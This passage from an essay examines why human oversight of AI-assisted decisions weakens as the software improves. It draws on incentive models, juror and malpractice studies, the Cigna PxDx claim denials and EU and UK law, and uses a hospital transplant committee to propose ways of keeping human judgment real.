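In practice the members are more likely to check the software's ranking than to start from nothing. A rough model of their choice, with invented numbers, is that checking pays when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × chance of being penalized for missing it × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose both chances are 0.5, the penalty is 1,000 and checking costs 10.

| AI's error rate | What checking saves on average | Penalty needed for checking to pay |
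|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | More than 400 |
| 4% | 10 | More than 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.5 | More than 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | More than 40,000 |

Members facing a penalty of 1,000 would check software that is wrong 10% of the time, but not software that is wrong 1% of the time.

The table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes people catch half of all errors however rare they are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on managing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. If the members caught only a quarter of the errors at the 1% rate, the penalty would have to exceed 8,000. They would catch even fewer if their judgment had declined from lack of practice.

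Better software can lead to worse decisions. With a penalty of 1,000, the members check software that errs 5% of the time, and 2.5% of its errors get through. If the hospital upgrades to software that errs 3% of the time, they stop checking and the full 3% get through. Something similar may have happened in Dell'Acqua's study *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically.

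*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. If an employer can't observe how hard people work and pays them only according to the accuracy of the finished output, the pay needed to maintain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate *p* approaches zero. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum needed grows in line with 1/*p*, so it is a hundred times higher at an error rate of 0.1% than at 10%. More elaborate pay schemes might slow this growth but can't stop it. The paper builds on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose "human-AI contracting paradox" is the subject of Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

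Accountability can avoid part of this problem because it relies on penalties as well as pay. Yin and colleagues assume the employer never takes money from anyone. A threatened fine of 40,000 costs the hospital nothing, and the members would rarely have to pay it. But people can lose a job only once, and a review panel may not want to ruin someone over one mistake that the best available software also made.

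Yin and colleagues propose that employers make the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to people who catch it. The reward for effort then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes by itself. A hospital could plant a false survival figure, but planting a moral mistake would be harder because the hospital would have to know the right answer in advance.

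### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues suggest another remedy, a bonus for people who choose to work alone and get the answer right. In their model, a bonus of λ/P_H exactly cancels the allowance for effort. With the numbers above, the bonus would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose whether to accept the answer or work alone. One group received 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group received 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to work alone. A third group received 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for working alone only when the AI's confidence was low.

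| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus made people look much more independent without making them more accurate. Some of those who gave the AI's answer had presumably worked it out themselves and agreed, but participants also described working alone just to collect the bonus.

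The targeted bonus did better, especially on the photographs where people could improve on the AI's answer. But with only 60 people in each group, the differences in overall accuracy are too small to be strong evidence. The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer photographs. It can help only while people still do better than the AI in some cases, and those cases will presumably become rarer as the AI improves.

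### How much of the decision is still theirs

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine's help. They call this causal responsibility, and the measure comes from their earlier paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018):

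causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how uncertain the person's choice is before the machine's output is known, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain it is afterwards. The share is zero for someone who always does what the machine suggests and 100% for someone whose choices are unrelated to the machine's output.

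In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors who had to reject items that seemed too long. An automated aid classified each item with a red or green light. Douer and Meyer made the lengths easier to tell apart for some students, who could be right about 87% of the time on their own, compared with about 69% for the others. They also used two aids, one about 69% accurate and the other about 87%. The predicted shares below assume that the students made the best possible use of the aid.

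| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker judge | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger judge | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger judge | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

As the aid improved, the students contributed less and were aware of it. On a seven-point scale, the weaker judges rated their own contribution at 4.3 with the less accurate aid and 2.5 with the better one. Douer and Meyer conclude that giving a person a formal role doesn't ensure that the person contributes anything meaningful.

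The weaker judges kept far more of the decision than the model recommended, which could give Yang some reassurance. But they did so because they overestimated their own ability, and they would have done better by just following the light.

The measure also can't distinguish weighing the software's advice from deferring to it. A committee that always ended up agreeing with the software would have a causal share of zero, however long it had argued.

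Another of Douer and Meyer's calculations better supports Yang. It considers an aid that is just as accurate as the better one but flags items on much weaker evidence, as though missing a defect were a disaster. A weaker judge who doesn't share that priority should then contribute 73% of the decision instead of 12%. A machine's skill therefore reduces the need for a person's judgment only if their priorities match. The committee's software could become extremely good at predicting survival, but the members would still have plenty to decide if it ranked patients by years of life saved and they cared more about urgency.

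### Jurors and doctors who overrule AI

In Holstein and colleagues' model, the penalty for a mistake is the same whether or not the person followed the AI. Research on medical malpractice suggests that in practice the penalty may be greater if the person rejected the AI's advice.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study that recruited 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a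 2023 repeat of the study with 1,202 US adults.

| Dose the doctor gave | 2020: AI agreed | 2020: AI disagreed | 2023: AI agreed | 2023: AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Five times larger | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, doctors scored 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. In 2023 the difference was only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. These figures don't support that prediction, but two surveys three years apart can't establish a trend.

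Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the doctors rated accepting its advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. When it recommended the larger dose, both they and the laypeople considered accepting and rejecting about equally reasonable. Doctors therefore seem to have some freedom when the AI suggests something unusual, but little protection if they depart from both the AI and normal practice.

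The pressure looks stronger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI, half did when they heard that an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when they heard that the AI had found it.

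Some participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, learning this reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI once they realise it makes mistakes. If so, the defence will get weaker as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

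Suppose that, in the earlier example, the penalty for a mistake stays at 9 if the person accepted the AI's answer but rises to 12 if she worked alone. She will now accept the answer of an AI that is right only 69% of the time, instead of 75%, so more accountability of this kind leads to less independent judgment.

It is less clear how far doctors respond to this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, about a third worried about their legal position when they overruled the AI. Only 6% said they looked less carefully at a scan after the AI had cleared it, though people may not notice or admit doing this.

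The pressure to use AI could eventually become a legal duty. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use them. They fear this would leave diagnosis to machines alone, and propose changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful role.

Jurors seem to care how a doctor reached a decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people considered the same kind of missed bleed. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, only 53% thought so, even though the wrong conclusion was the same.

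### Answering for reasons

Yang could reply that these models describe the wrong kind of accountability. In them, people get into trouble only when something turns out to be wrong, so the pressure falls as errors become rarer. But moral decisions are judged by the reasons for them. Daniel's family can ask why the committee passed him over even if the software hasn't made a mistake in ten years. If the committee answers that the software is nearly always right, the family still won't know whether his distance from the clinic should have counted.

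Suppose a review panel picks one case in twenty and asks the members to justify their choice, and that members who haven't thought about the case fail to satisfy the panel half the time. With the same penalty of 1,000, thinking the case through lowers their expected penalty by 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 25. That is more than the 10 assigned to the effort of thinking, and it doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which workers rewarded for visible checking are less inclined to hand over a task without verifying the result.

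The law could also require reasons. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors shouldn't have a duty to rely on an AI system just because it has better statistics. On her view, that duty arises only if the doctor's institution has endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for the doctor to make an informed judgment about the particular patient.

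This is a good reply because it explains why accountability might keep people thinking about moral questions after it stops making them check facts, and the explanation doesn't depend on the software being bad at anything.

### Reasons written by the AI

But an AI can write the reasons too. The committee could approve the ranking in two minutes, then ask a language model for a page on why Ruth's longer expected survival outweighed Daniel's greater need. If the panel had picked Daniel's case and the committee had chosen him, the model could have written just as fluently about urgency and fairness to people who live far away. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote plausible advice for both sides of the same dilemma.

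In the example above, members who hadn't thought about a case failed to satisfy the panel half the time. If AI-written reasons cut this to one time in twenty, thinking is worth only 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 2.5, which is less than the effort it takes. The incentive created by the duty to explain then weakens as AI gets better at writing justifications, just as the incentive created by the duty to get the right answer weakened as AI made fewer mistakes.

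Holstein and colleagues' study provides some indirect evidence that people would take this route. It paid participants a flat bonus for choosing to work alone, and many chose to, then submitted the AI's answer. Their task involved photographs and a few pence, so committee members making a life-or-death decision about a patient might well be more conscientious. But they would also find it easier to excuse themselves, because borrowing a well-made argument feels less like cheating than copying an answer.

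Yang might say that the members still have to read the page before they present it, and that reading good reasons is a way of engaging with them. Sometimes it will be, because a member who reads that distance lowered Daniel's predicted survival may ask whether that was fair, and she is then exercising judgment even if she didn't write the sentence. But people who read AI advice often seem to check only that nothing looks wrong, and a page written to defend a decision is unlikely to draw attention to the best objection to it.

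The panel could use another AI to look for weak justifications, but someone would then have to check that AI's work. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that when people delegate verification this way, the chain has to end with a human reviewer, because accountability rests with a person. That reviewer would face the same choice as the committee, with a well-written page that an AI has judged sound and little chance of finding anything wrong.

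A written explanation is also the easiest kind to copy from an AI. The chair would find it harder to answer without notes when Daniel's mother asks whether they would have chosen her son if he had lived next door to the clinic.

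## Accountability arrangements that call for real judgment

Daniel's mother can ask the chair her question only if the hospital arranges a meeting, and the chair can answer honestly only if the committee considered Daniel's distance from the clinic before it voted. Most rules on AI-assisted decisions require only that a person make or approve the final decision. They don't ensure that this person has the means to judge it.

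### Blame without control

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The safety driver was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to introduce its term for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

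Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works.

Elish's other examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had kept the reactor running during weeks of trouble with a pipe.

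The threat of heavier penalties wouldn't have given the operators a gauge. Blaming operators also gives the people who design control rooms less reason to improve them.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, see the same danger in hospitals. Usually the software recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or substitutes a different decision. If the patient comes to harm, English law makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to identify a defect in software that hardly anyone can inspect, under a 1987 law that doesn't seem to cover software supplied on its own. The hospital normally pays for a clinician's negligence, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares among his interests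 that he is "a potential liability sink".)

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns that clinicians may face claims for rejecting good advice from software as well as for following bad advice, according to Mondaq.

### Oversight rules that excuse bad systems

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a human will check it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2021) collected 41 policies of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress the official's freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining "meaningful".

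Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and explanations can make them trust a system more even when it is wrong. The promise of oversight also makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and lets those who chose it blame someone else.

Police in Detroit arrested a man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, who had investigated badly but had not chosen the system.

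Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. If a machine predicts better than people do, it makes little sense to have people correct its predictions. But the ethics committee has to decide whether distance should count against Daniel, and no survival estimate can determine that. The members should still take seriously Green's finding that, in experiments, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A committee that sees two survival figures may likewise start to treat survival as the main question.

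Green cites some encouraging evidence from an evaluation of a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But he thinks agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Under his proposal, an agency would justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including this evidence for any oversight it planned, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

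At present the hospital's managers can buy the software and tell the committee to be careful. Under Green's proposal, they would first have to show that committee members can find the software's mistakes.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna offer an extreme example of people signing without judging. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how Cigna handled these reviews under a system called PxDx. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each diagnosis, and a computer picked out claims that didn't match. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

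Company records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

One of her denial letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, over a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only an earlier test could have revealed. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

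This technology was simple, so people don't need an impressive machine to hand over their judgment. The doctors' names were on the letters, and every month they received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. They had to answer for their speed, but almost nobody asked them for a medical reason, because almost nobody appealed.

Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected requests without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because reviews happen after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

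Several patients sued. Cigna argued that its doctors still made the decisions because a medical director approved each denial. The judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plan promised a determination by a medical director, and letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

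Judges have to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations are true, so this isn't a finding that Cigna did what they allege. The judge also found that three of the patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial date is 30 November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

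### What European and British law require

The EU's AI Act addresses this kind of signing more directly than most laws. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

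Neither article applies yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Medical devices fall under the later date, according to the National Law Review, so the hospital could have until then if the committee's software counts as one.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. People can know about the bias and still show it, and a supplier might claim that a page in the manual is enough. Article 26 looks more useful because an inspector could check much of it, such as whether a committee member can reject the ranking without asking permission and whether the hospital has given her time to read the file.

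Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, this lets an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign off on each automated decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for credit agencies to avoid responsibility for decisions based on their scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA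 wouldn't have had to.

By the same reasoning, if an ethics committee in the EU adopted nearly every ranking, a court might treat the ranking as the decision. Daniel would then have rights against whoever produced it. This gives hospitals a reason to make sure their committees really decide, but a hospital could instead comply with the rules for automated decisions and leave the committee as it is.

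The UK included a similar idea in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act loosened the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept stricter ones for sensitive information such as health data, so the test would still matter for a British hospital. The Act doesn't specify how much thought makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

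### Testing whether anyone is judging

These laws work only if somebody can tell whether a person exercised judgment or just signed off. How often people overrule the machine is an unreliable measure of this. Ben Green reports that European and British guidance warned that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But people should usually agree with software that is right 99% of the time, and a committee that needed to show enough disagreements could overrule the software in cases where it hardly mattered.

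Review time is a more reliable measure of judgment when it is very short. A doctor can't have read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a committee that sits for two hours may have spent most of that time on paperwork. A minimum review time can therefore expose the worst cases, but it doesn't show that reviewers who meet it are thinking.

Planted errors give stronger evidence. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice, and a hospital could do the same with false survival figures. If it planted five errors in a year, a committee that catches half of all errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so a committee that misses all five is very probably not checking properly.

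Showing that a committee is *good* at checking takes many more tests. To establish with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one error in ten, it would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row. An insurer handling 300,000 claims could run that test in a day, but a committee with fifty cases a year could not. Planted errors also take up members' time, and somebody has to make sure none of them affects a real patient.

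Planted errors don't test moral judgment, so the hospital should also test for deference. It could show old cases to two groups of members, reversing the software's ranking for one group. Groups that judge for themselves should mostly choose the same patient, while groups that defer will choose different ones because they follow the ranking they were shown.

Some disagreement would be normal, since people sometimes change their minds about the same pair of patients even without seeing a ranking. A ranking can also be a legitimate reason to reconsider. The hospital would therefore have to look at members' explanations as well as their votes, and it should tell them beforehand that some practice cases contain altered rankings.

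Any such test needs repeating, because a committee that passes in its first month with the software might fail in its third year. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

### Deciding before seeing the ranking

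Testing can show that people have stopped judging, but a hospital would rather prevent it. It could have members record their own view before they see the software's output. Green calls such measures promising. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

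Another problem is that people become defensive once they have committed themselves to a view, as Tetlock and colleagues found. A member who announces that Daniel should have the liver may resist a good argument for Ruth. It would be safer to have members write down their views privately, call them provisional and include what might change their minds.

The hospital could also do without a ranking. Lawton and colleagues suggest software that predicts what would happen under each option and leaves the choice to the patient and clinician. For someone with diabetes, it might estimate the risk of a heart attack under each treatment without recommending one. In the same way, the committee could see how long each patient would probably live with and without the liver. This would give members less to defer to, but they would lose the benefit of a ranking in cases where it was better than their own.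 The figures would still draw their attention to survival.

### Reasons for the person affected

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that people who make grave decisions owe a justification based on the particular case, not just on the system's general reliability. They add that a person may still follow the software if they have reflected on the decision and can defend it.

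A duty to give such reasons has to apply even when nobody asks for them. Cigna's patients could demand a closer look, but Cigna expected 95% of them not to. A hospital could offer every family a meeting and have a panel question the committee about randomly chosen cases, including those in which nobody complained.

The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiments on accountability didn't test whether a duty to a patient's family makes an ethics committee notice more. The duty would also have drawbacks. The chair can't reveal Ruth's medical history, the meeting may be painful for everyone, and a hospital afraid of being sued may have its lawyers write the explanation. Since AI can also write the explanation, the family needs a chance to ask questions in person.

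### Software that asks questions

In 2022 Cornelissen and colleagues proposed "reflection machines", which question users about their decisions instead of recommending one. Their prototype for medicine and law showed that such a system was feasible, but not that it improved anyone's decisions. A reflection machine might prompt the committee to consider which facts about Daniel the ranking leaves out, or what would have to be different for him to come first.

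Jovchevski and colleagues favour such systems, but only where people have some time, because they accept that people with only seconds to decide can't stop to answer questions. They also accept that answering could become a box-ticking routine, but think that unpredictable follow-up questions would help. That may work unless members have a chatbot answer for them.

Another objection is that the questioner may have biases of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues think this matters less than bias in an ordinary adviser, because a question gives people no answer to adopt. But questions still direct people's attention, so if the software always asked about survival and never about fairness, the members could discuss the case thoughtfully and still overlook the issue of Daniel's distance.

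### Time and the authority to refuse

A reviewer needs time to find a problem and the authority to act on it. Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, reviewed cases that nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her bosses didn't want to hear about such errors and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster.

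Day exercised the judgment that Yang hopes for, and she says she nearly lost her job for it. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't be called automation bias. That seems right, because the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

The time that judgment takes is expensive. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. A hospital or insurer that won't pay for that time shouldn't claim that its staff are exercising judgment.

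Giving people authority takes fewer resources, but organisations can easily undermine it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff can depart from an algorithm. This discourages careless departures, but it also makes agreement the easy option. A hospital could instead ask for the same explanation whichever patient the committee chose. The drone experiment suggests that people need more than one option to feel responsible, but not a long list.

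More freedom to overrule software doesn't guarantee better decisions. Green cites evidence that American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The hospital should therefore record whom it helps and harms when it overrules the software. If the committee does so mainly in favour of patients who resemble its members, the record will eventually show this, though it could take years if there are few cases.

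### Sharing liability

If clinicians are liability sinks, one remedy is to make developers and employers bear more of the cost. Fotheringham and Smith (2024) suggest in *Accidental injustice* that the law could pool the risk. Clinicians and developers could, for instance, pay into a shared insurance scheme that compensates patients. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software. The new rules are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they let courts presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

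Sharing liability gives developers a stronger reason to fix their software, which they can do far more easily than clinicians. But it could also make clinicians less careful. If a shared fund pays for every mistake and nobody asks further questions, the committee has less reason to read the file.

The hospital can avoid this by separating the duty to pay from the duty to explain. It and the supplier could compensate the families, while the committee's members would still have to explain their choice. With little reason to fear financial ruin, the members might be more willing to admit that they had overlooked something.

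### The committee's procedure, step by step

Put together, these arrangements might have changed how the committee handled Ruth and Daniel:

1. **Before buying the software,** the managers make the supplier disclose every input and publish the list. They learn that the survival estimate includes distance from the clinic, and have months to consider whether it should.
2. **Before seeing the ranking,** each member reads both files and privately writes down a provisional choice with reasons. Their notes show who has read the files and whether anyone has noticed the distance unprompted.
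3. **After seeing the ranking,** members write down whether they have changed their minds, and why. If four of seven switch from Daniel to Ruth and none of them gives a new reason, they have probably deferred.
4. **Before the vote,** the software asks what would have put Daniel first. Someone reruns it as though he lived next door to the clinic. If he now comes out ahead, the members know that distance decided the ranking. It may genuinely lower his chances of survival, so they still have to discuss whether it is fair to count it.
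5. **At the vote,** members may choose either patient and must explain their choice equally fully either way. An explanation that would fit any two patients suggests that they haven't thought about these two.
6. **After the decision,** the chair meets Daniel's family and answers questions without notes. A committee that had signed within two minutes would find this difficult, even with an excellent written statement.
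7. **Every few months,** members work through old files that contain planted errors and reversed rankings. Falling scores would show that they were checking less, or getting worse at it, as they grew used to the software.

The rerun in step four probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes a few minutes, doesn't rely on anyone's honesty or attentiveness, and turns a hidden feature of the software into a question the members have to answer. But it works only if somebody thinks to change the distance, so the managers need the list of inputs.

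None of these steps would catch an unfair conclusion that the committee reached after discussing distance carefully. Daniel's family would need someone independent to appeal to, as van Terheyden did, and preferably an answer before the operation. A donated liver usually lasts only about twelve hours in ordinary cold storage, so the committee would have to finish steps two to five in an hour or two to leave time for any appeal.

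A hospital can reasonably do this for fifty livers a year, but no insurer could do it for 300,000 small claims. Where the law allowed it, such an insurer would do better to automate openly. It could publish its list, issue the denials in the company's name, and have its doctors spend their time on appeals and a random sample of cases. Patients would then know that no doctor had looked at their claim, and more of them might ask for a doctor to review it.
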